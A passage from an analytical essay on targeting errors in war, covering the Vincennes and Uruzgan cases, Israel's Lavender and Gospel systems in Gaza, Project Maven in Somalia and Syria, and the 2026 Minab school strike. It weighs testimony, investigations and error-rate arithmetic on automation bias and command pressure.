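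Rogers's crew made a similar mistake in a few minutes when they counted the aircraft's silence against it. An attacker would ignore warnings, but the silence was much weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed in the ship's control room. Fogarty thought the Iranian pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

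To use the extra time well, someone has to ask what the scene would look like if the theory were wrong. On the Vincennes, one officer raised the possibility of an airliner, and an altitude readout would have supported it. In Uruzgan, the sighting of children should have prompted the same question. In both cases, the people with the right information reached those with the authority to fire only through a raised hand or a vague radio message. A display that shows altitude would have helped on the ship, and both Fogarty and Crowe recommended examining one. It would be harder to design a display that makes a commander take a sighting of children seriously.

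AI software might have helped the ground commander in Uruzgan if it had listed the evidence for and against the target and kept the reports of children on the list. But if it had learned from the drone crew's own reports, it would have learned to count prayer as a sign of the Taliban. If it had then flagged the convoy, the crew could have taken the flag as independent support for their own assumption.

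### What investigators can and cannot establish

Inquiries are good at establishing the order of events, at least when machines kept a record. Without the Aegis tapes, Fogarty would have had to rely on several sailors who sincerely remembered a descending aircraft. Even with the tapes, analysts could not recover what Rogers and the two most senior advisers had done at their consoles. Investigators can also describe procedures and habits, such as the Army's instruction to trust the Patriot. Proving that a habit caused a particular death is harder, because crews had the same training before the nine missile engagements that went well.

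Investigators also depend on the institutions they examine. The British board that investigated the Tornado shootdown listed failings in the Patriot's criteria, rules and training as well as the fault in the aircraft. US Central Command's inquiry emphasised the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry took 12 months, partly because its members had trouble getting American technical data in a usable format, as the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted in its *Twenty-First Report*.

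A bigger limitation is that armies investigate attacks that happened, so their files leave out the mistakes that reviewers caught. Imagine two armies that each kill civilians in ten mistaken strikes. In the first, software and analysts proposed 1,000 wrong targets and reviewers stopped 990. In the second, they proposed ten and reviewers stopped none. Each army would have ten investigation files, probably full of ignored warnings and untested assumptions, and a reader could not tell from them which army's reviewers had stopped 99 per cent of the errors.

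Averted mistakes usually go unrecorded, and the few exceptions tend to come to light by accident. American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the Vincennes disaster, two of them airliners. Fogarty's report describes an incident on 8 June in which the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another airliner. The incident is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy had to apologise.

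Armies could collect such cases deliberately. The American study *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) announced a shared page for information about civilian casualties that would also cover "near-incidents". The page was on a classified network, so outsiders could not use it to work out how often somebody's doubt had stopped a strike.

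## Testimony and reporting on Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from soldiers who spoke to journalists anonymously and from the military's replies. The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Over the next six weeks Israel killed some 15,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, whose count does not separate civilians from fighters. The accounts of targets approved in seconds come from this campaign.

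### What the three systems do

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects to attack, which the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) do not dispute. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to examine. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems for a December 2024 investigation. It reported that one algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

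The fullest account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. According to the Post's sources, being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise a person's score.

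"Where's Daddy?" tracks people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered the family home. Nadibaidze and colleagues think it uses mobile phone locations. It does not assess whether the person is a militant, so it also tracks people whom Lavender marked by mistake.

The IDF's strongest denial concerns Lavender, which it told the Guardian in April 2024 was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also denied using any AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in early 2023 by an Israeli colonel in charge of military data science. In a recording obtained by +972, the colonel described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, adding that people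 make the final decisions. But the colonel was describing a 2021 operation and did not name the software, so the lecture does not prove that Lavender worked this way in 2023.

Both descriptions may be partly right. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the military intended Lavender as a repository for looking people up, but that officers may have used it to validate targets. The New York Times later reported evidence for this in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen of them described databases, including Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. Three officers said that in some units, being listed in Lavender was enough to confirm a man as a militant.

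### The claims and the replies

The table compares the main claims of +972's sources with the military's replies to the Guardian and its longer statement, which it updated in October 2026.

| Claim by +972's sources | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. | Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. |
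| Officers spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, only to make sure it was a man. | Analysts must verify independently that each target is lawful, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. |
| Staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections, found 90 per cent of them right, and the army then approved its sweeping use. | Neither Lavender nor Gospel may be the sole basis for a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". |
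| Officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. | Commanders must weigh the expected harm in each strike individually, and do not strike if it would be excessive. |
| The army systematically bombed marked men at home with their families. | The IDF "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. |

Many of the military's replies describe what the rules require. The rules could have required analysts to verify every target even if some analysts did not, as the testimony says, so the two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. The military did make a claim about practice when it told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

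The claim about civilian deaths has the best support. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, including those on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars in Gaza the limit had rarely reached ten. The Times verified the military records it used with officers who knew their content. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that they were lawful. On 5 November the military began requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

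Such a limit protects people only if officers know how many are in the building. Officers often estimated this from phone use in the surrounding district, assuming that a building's residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours. On 16 November 2023 the military struck the Malaka family's house, later saying that it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If phone use nearby had fallen by 90 per cent, the method would have put one or two people in the house, and an officer could have approved the strike while observing the limit. But 52 people were inside because relatives had taken shelter there, and survivors counted at least 42 dead. Human Rights Watch (2024) also criticised the military's digital tools for relying on faulty data and "inexact approximations".

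### How long a review would take

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 cases take about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each they take about 6,170. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock, and that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and did nothing else, they would have needed this long to review the whole list:

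| Time per person | Hours of work | Time for 100 analysts on duty around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 19 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 | 2.6 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 77 days |

The soldiers also had other work, such as vetting Gospel's suggestions. The figure of 37,000 was a peak, and outsiders do not know how many of those people the army reviewed or attacked. Even so, the army could probably have spent ten minutes on each person. To investigate each one for five hours, commanders would have had to attack far fewer people than they did in the first weeks.

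A senior officer identified as B. told +972 of doing "dozens" of the 20-second checks a day. Sixty such checks would take 20 minutes in total. At ten minutes each, they would fill a ten-hour shift, a heavy but possible workload.

### What a 10 per cent error rate means

Lavender's 10 per cent error rate is a share of the people it selected, unlike the rates in the base-rate calculation for a screened city, because the staff sampled only the people it selected. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. An article published by the Lieber Institute at West Point likewise infers that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. If the sample contained 300 people, the true number could range from about 2,400 to 5,000 because of sampling error alone.

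A ten-minute check would have taken about 5,960 more hours of work in total than the 20-second check. If it had caught half of the 3,700 errors, that would have been a little over three hours for each person spared. The check for sex would have caught the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind.

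The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so the rate does not mean that 3,700 people died by mistake. It also does not mean that nine out of ten of the dead were militants. Another officer, A., gave the example of a house containing one Hamas operative and ten civilians. If 100 strikes on such houses kill everyone inside and Lavender correctly identified 90 of the 100 targets, 90 of the 1,100 dead are militants, or 8 per cent. With perfect identification, the share would be 9 per cent. The decision to bomb people at home affects the civilian toll far more than the software's accuracy does.

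The 90 per cent figure also holds only for the cut-off at which staff tested it. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine marked police officers and civil defence workers. As a hypothetical example, if 10 per cent of the 20,000 people with the highest ratings were wrongly marked, and a lower cut-off added 17,000 more, of whom 40 per cent were wrongly marked, the list would contain 8,800 wrongly marked people, or 24 per cent, but officers might still quote the 90 per cent figure.

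It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. They tested for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

### Trust in the machine or orders from above

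Officers might approve a target in 20 seconds because they trust the machine too much. They might also do it because their commanders have set a low standard of proof and want many targets. Training could help with excessive trust, but it would do little about the orders. If officers are ordered to check only that the target is a man, those who doubt the machine will approve the same people as those who trust it.

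Some of the testimony is consistent with excessive trust. B. said the system "has proven itself" and trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Officers also checked Lavender's selections more at first and less after they kept proving correct, which resembles automation complacency. But B. knew about the 10 per cent error rate. Someone who approves every selection knowing that one in ten is wrong has not necessarily overestimated the machine, and may have decided, or accepted someone else's decision, that this many errors are tolerable.

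There is more evidence that policy shaped how carefully officers checked targets. They saved careful checks for important ones. An intelligence source who defended the use of Lavender said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. If officers had thought the machine was nearly always right, they would have had little reason to check the senior commanders either. Officers were also under pressure to produce more targets. Five officers told the Times that superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number each day, and B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Another of +972's sources added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

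On the first day of the war, commanders widened the range of targets and raised the limit on civilian casualties. The air force then used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. According to +972's sources, the army did not approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. The army therefore allowed attacks on junior militants at home before it relied most heavily on software to find them.

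The Post's reporting partly supports this explanation. According to two of its sources, the military originally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a prediction by Lavender, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. That decision came from above, but an intelligence officer also told the Post that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another source thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said "they sometimes cut all the work." The testimony does not show whether these soldiers trusted the software too much or were trying to satisfy superiors who wanted targets.

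Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. They conclude that the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The evidence supports their conclusion about commanders, but they go too far in dismissing the early accounts. The Post's three-minute minimum is evidence against 20 seconds as a general figure. But one of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which takes seconds to check.

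The amount of verification probably differed between units, since at least eight officers told the Times that it varied. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him speak about his role in Hamas's military wing, while others accepted a listing in Lavender. This variation suggests that local rules and commanders, and not just the software, affected how much officers deferred to it, although the units also had different tasks and amounts of time.

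Excessive trust may have mattered more higher up the chain of command. Former commanders told the Post they had worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed many of the tools. Intelligence reports to senior commanders did not state whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. Participants in the experiment on Israeli personnel were warier of strikes when they knew software had supplied the information, but a commander who does not know the source cannot react that way. If the army kept relying on the 90 per cent figure after lowering the cut-off, the institution itself showed automation bias, even if every analyst was only following orders.

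Critics writing in 2026 blame Israel's leaders or the design of the software rather than the individual reviewer. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI served the leaders' aims by producing targets at unprecedented speed and making mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, a quick approval was useful to the army even when the reviewer checked nothing, because it put a human decision on record. The researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak blame the software's design, as the title of their interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), indicates. For example, whoever labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data helped decide who would be on the target list before any officer reviewed it.

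### How far to rely on the testimony

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully assess the reported claims without access to the military's systems. The witnesses are anonymous, partly because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission, so readers cannot check what each of them could have seen. The three news organisations may also have interviewed some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than three separate confirmations. The orders the Times reviewed, however, do not depend on anyone's memory.

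The witnesses also disagree about timing. One of +972's sources, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks and added everyone on them to the tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right about the whole army, the bombing of junior militants ended at about the time Lavender's lists became most influential. E. may have been describing a single unit, or some of the witnesses may have the dates wrong.

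People who talk to journalists may be more troubled by what they did than their colleagues are. But several of these witnesses defended the use of Lavender, and they had little reason to invent details that make their own work look careless. They may still exaggerate the role of the machine or of their commanders to make their own seem smaller. The military has an incentive to understate both, because it is a party to the war and its government faces a genocide case at the International Court of Justice. It could answer many of the questions by releasing logs of how long analysts kept each case open and which intelligence they looked at, but it has not published any.

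Even with complete logs, no one could tell whether fewer people would have died without the software. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. Without it, the army might have run out of targets and bombed less, or it might have bombed as much with worse information. One of +972's sources thought that even the homes of junior militants were more ethical targets than the evacuated high-rises that the army destroyed for "deterrence". The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in such bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without these systems.

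The army could learn by comparing units that accepted a man's listing in Lavender as proof with units that insisted on overhearing the man himself. For that, it would need to know whom each strike killed. But 11 officers involved in choosing targets said the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths, even when it reviewed a strike.

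## The record of the American Maven system, from Somalia to Iran

The United States has used AI from Project Maven to analyse drone video in combat since December 2017. Outsiders have counted civilian deaths in one of its campaigns before and after American forces began using the software. Project Maven later produced the targeting platform that American forces used against Iran in 2026. On the first day of that war, they attacked a site the platform had recommended, which turned out to be a primary school.

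### From drone video to a planning tool

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes two strands of the project. Contractors used huge amounts of drone video and other imagery to train computer-vision algorithms to detect people and vehicles. The Pentagon also wanted a single screen combining data from drones, radar, satellites and text. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its involvement. It was replaced by Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose product is the Maven Smart System.

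The new platform covers far more of the targeting cycle than computer vision does. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging inside one program. The program suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them and work out the fuel and munitions for each attack. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes.

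A command can use the time Maven saves to check targets or to prepare more of them. Suppose that preparing a target took four hours by hand and takes ten minutes with Maven. Preparing 1,000 targets would take about 170 hours instead of 4,000, which would leave almost four hours to check each one. In practice the number of targets grew. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, and that in March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding.

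Maven's computer vision was poor at first. *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Later Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showed that Maven identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone (2026) cites these later figures in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, an article for Military Times and Air Force Times.

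### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

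The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, when Manson's book appeared.

Even if the men were farm workers, as Barakat says, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the human observers had overlooked, as its designers intended. But detecting a vehicle does not reveal who is inside. Until then the three men had been safe because nobody had noticed them. Every extra detection gives a commander another decision to make, and an unexplained vehicle near a night raid can easily look like enemy reinforcements. If software doubles the number of civilian vehicles that commanders notice, and they misjudge the same share as before, the number of mistaken attacks doubles too.

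### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached the Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, where American special forces were stationed. By then the United States had been fighting al-Shabaab and other insurgents in the country for over a decade with raids and drone strikes. The project trained its first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, and Manson writes that the risks of "messing up weren't as high" there.

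Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
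| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike.

That higher average is based on few events. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. A gap of this size can easily arise by chance, and one attack on a crowded house would noticeably change either average. The counts are also minimums for alleged strikes, so they could shift if local media began covering the war better or worse.

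A bigger problem with blaming Maven is that other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors.

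Looser rules would likely raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, because they allow attacks that the old standard would have stopped. The observed rate of 0.52 deaths per strike therefore doesn't show whether Maven saved lives or made matters worse, unless we know what the rate would have been under the new rules alone. For example, Maven made matters worse if that rate would have been 0.45, but saved lives if it would have been 0.60.

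Researchers would have to compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules to separate the two effects. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concludes that establishing its role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". Analysts may often have ignored the first models because they did so badly in unfamiliar terrain, although models trained on Somali footage may have done better in Somalia. Shabibi's claim that there is no evidence of Maven reducing civilian harm is fair, but the headline about rising deaths could lead readers to conclude that Maven caused the rise, which the figures cannot show. The Somali record also doesn't support Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

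### The school in Minab

Shortly before 11:30 a.m. on 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The American and Israeli attack on the country had just begun, and staff were sending children home. Airwars (2026) collected accounts from survivors, parents and Iranian media. Many bereaved parents said the strike came within 30 minutes of the first notice that the school was closing. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that after the first missile, the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, and that a second missile then hit that area.

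The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above. Most of the pupils who died were boys, although news reports often call it a girls' school.

Early death tolls were higher than the later official count. In March, Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175 dead, and Iranian state media gave 168. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) still gave about 180 in late May.

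Airwars adds a name from a government's list to its minimum death toll only after an independent source confirms it. It could at first confirm 152 deaths, and by October its minimum was 157, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The condition of the bodies probably explains part of the confusion, since an Iranian official said that about 40 per cent could not be identified at first. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that a complete list of the dead and the number of munitions were still missing.

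### How the school stayed on the target list

American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2017, the school appears to have had walls and separate entrances that cut it off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Torpey (2026) reports these details in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

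In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. According to The Decoder, that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old imagery, but no one updated its entry. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had much the same cause.

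It is unclear whether anyone asked intelligence agencies to vet the site, which is optional. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did review its targets before the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 few people were left to fill the posts.

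Albergotti's sources say people look over each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd normally ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. But reviewers with outdated information had little reason to find the site odd, and so little reason to request the comparison, which was the check most likely to raise doubt.

Officials told Bloomberg that the pace of the opening day left less time for additional confirmation. There were also fewer people to do it. Across the Department of Defense, the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site before the launch. The rush helps to explain why nobody caught the error at the end, but not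 why the entry had been wrong since about 2017, through years without that time pressure.

### The dispute over AI's part

People immediately suspected AI, particularly Claude, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had quarrelled publicly days before the war. In March more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the defence secretary what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site.

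The first reports from inside the government suggested that old data was the cause. On 11 March a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that an initial investigation appeared to show that the United States was responsible, and the newspaper attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. They thought the IRGC compound had come from a list Central Command had maintained for decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets.

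Other commentators agreed that a chatbot was not to blame. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that Claude had apparently not played a decisive role. Lawfare grouped the strike with American mistakes made without generative AI, including the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that senior officials had said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven could therefore have contributed to the strike even if Claude did not play a decisive role.

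The Pentagon did not release its official findings. On 19 May the head of Central Command told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end", and in July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By then CNN had reported a more damaging account, which the local broadcaster KEYT carried. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely outdated. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

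According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Two days later, Bloomberg published an account, summarised by Torpey, in which officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on Maven. The Minab site was one of the candidates entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected the software to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

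This is compatible with most of what Albergotti's sources said in March. They explained how a school came to be listed as a military site, which was a human failure over many years. The officials in September explained why the mistake was not caught in the final preparations, which was partly because of the software. But the March account limited AI's role to unknown or moving targets, which is hard to reconcile with the September account if Maven recommended the site for the first day.

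Bloomberg's sources describe an omission error. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If software catches 18 of the 20 and raises no false alarms, a record without a warning has a 0.2 per cent chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't check for this, the chance remains 2 per cent. People who wrongly believe that it checks will underestimate the danger tenfold, even if they don't think the software is especially capable.

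CNN's account describes a different failure, in which commanders saw a warning and went ahead, overriding a machine rather than deferring to it. Better training in the software's limits would not have changed their decision. The two accounts could both be true, because the warnings were in databases and the people who used Maven may not have been the commanders who saw them. The two failures call for different remedies, but without the review outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

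Each party also has an interest in the answer. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no sign that its software failed. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Officials may find it easier to admit that they relied too much on a commercial tool than that they decided to ignore warnings. The sources in all these reports are anonymous, and Bloomberg's account of the review has not been checked against the document.

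The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Few people had suggested otherwise. American doctrine requires human approval, and the dispute is over what the person who approved the strike had checked. The Pentagon had not released its findings when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and a United Nations fact-finding mission has concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

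There is no public account of Maven fabricating the military base. Torpey mentions a separate case of fabrication, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. An officer can guard against a fabricated claim by asking for its source, but in Minab the claim had a source, the official database, which was wrong.

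### Whether better data fusion would have caught the error

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can take in more information than analysts can, and a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search might have revealed the error. According to Reuters, a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they want automated checks against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing whatever looks wrong.

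Events since the strike give this argument some support. Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, the software could have been modified before the war to do roughly what its users thought it was doing. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them.

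The case is strong for this particular error because the evidence was public and several years old, but it is weaker for errors in general, since wartime changes of use, such as families sheltering in an empty office, may not appear in any listing. Lewis also said that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

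Somebody also has to act on the warnings. If a cross-check flagged one in ten of 1,000 targets and each flag took an hour to resolve, the work would take 100 hours. Central Command's old team of ten could have done it in ten hours. The one person left on the team would have needed two and a half working weeks, so commanders who wanted the list for the first day would still have had the same reason to go ahead before the flags were resolved.

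## Field research on how crews and institutions produce a target

The analyst's 2019 note about the site in Minab never reached the official target database. Sociologists, geographers and political scientists study how such failures happen, using interviews, radio transcripts, official documents and, rarely, time spent inside a unit. They argue that belief in a target grows as its file passes through people, screens and routines. Whether doubt stops the file depends on who may voice it, to whom, and with what consequences.

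### Six months with a task force in Iraq

The most detailed inside account is *Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017), which describes an American special operations task force in Anbar, in western Iraq. Lindsay, a scholar, served on its staff as a Navy reservist in 2007 and 2008. In six months the unit carried out over 200 raids and detained over 300 people. The unit used drones only to film, and people chose the targets.

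Many targets began with an informant. The unit's collectors asked mainly about suspects, and their reports could be as vague as "the man with a mustache wearing a dishdasha is a terrorist", which fits almost any Iraqi man in a traditional robe. Collectors resented being questioned ("My sources don't lie!"). To protect secret sources, staff also hid the origin of phone intercepts, sometimes by presenting an intercept as an agent's report. An analyst with two reports therefore might not be able to tell whether they came from different sources.

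Analysts then drew diagrams of who knew whom. A line marked "associated" could make a delivery boy a suspect. Lindsay cites a case in Afghanistan in which a special operations unit confused a local political operative with an insurgent's pseudonym and attacked an election convoy. In Anbar, the diagrams fed into a PowerPoint package that presented the target as a "bad guy" and left out most of the uncertainty. Units usually sent in their raid plans at the last minute, which made headquarters less likely to refuse. If headquarters questioned the intelligence, the unit could reply that the raid would be good practice for its Iraqi partners, which made it matter less whether the target was the right man.

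The intelligence analysts, known as "techs", were the people best placed to object to a target. They outnumbered the "operators", the Navy SEALs who carried out the raids, by two to one but had lower social standing. Operators pressed techs for targets but rarely had to silence them, since the techs censored themselves. They did so partly because supplying a target let them share in the hunt. Each hour of surveillance also made a target harder to question, since it seemed to confirm that the target was worth the effort.

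Doubts about the target did not return after the raid. When a prisoner revealed nothing, SEALs often blamed the interrogator, because otherwise they would have had to accept that they had risked their lives to seize a man who was innocent or knew nothing. The spreadsheet for tracking missions had no column for the target's name, so finding out how often raids caught the intended person would have required reconciling records scattered across a server with more than a million files, many of them duplicates.

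The same staff could be careful about other mistakes. Commanders refused raids mostly because of the danger to American personnel. They also worried about "dry holes", raids that found nobody, because these wasted borrowed aircraft and looked bad in the statistics. Lindsay concludes that the unit was better at controlling errors that hurt its own people than errors in choosing whom to raid. This is good evidence that people doubt more effectively when they would suffer for being wrong, because the office and its computers were the same in both cases.

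The unit's lawyers provide a weaker comparison. The first looked for reasons to refuse missions and was unpopular with the operators, while the successor looked for ways to approve them and was better liked. But Lindsay served only with the successor and gives no refusal rates for either. Lindsay also acknowledges a bias toward fewer raids, as the officer responsible for work with local tribes.

### What drone crews see and hear

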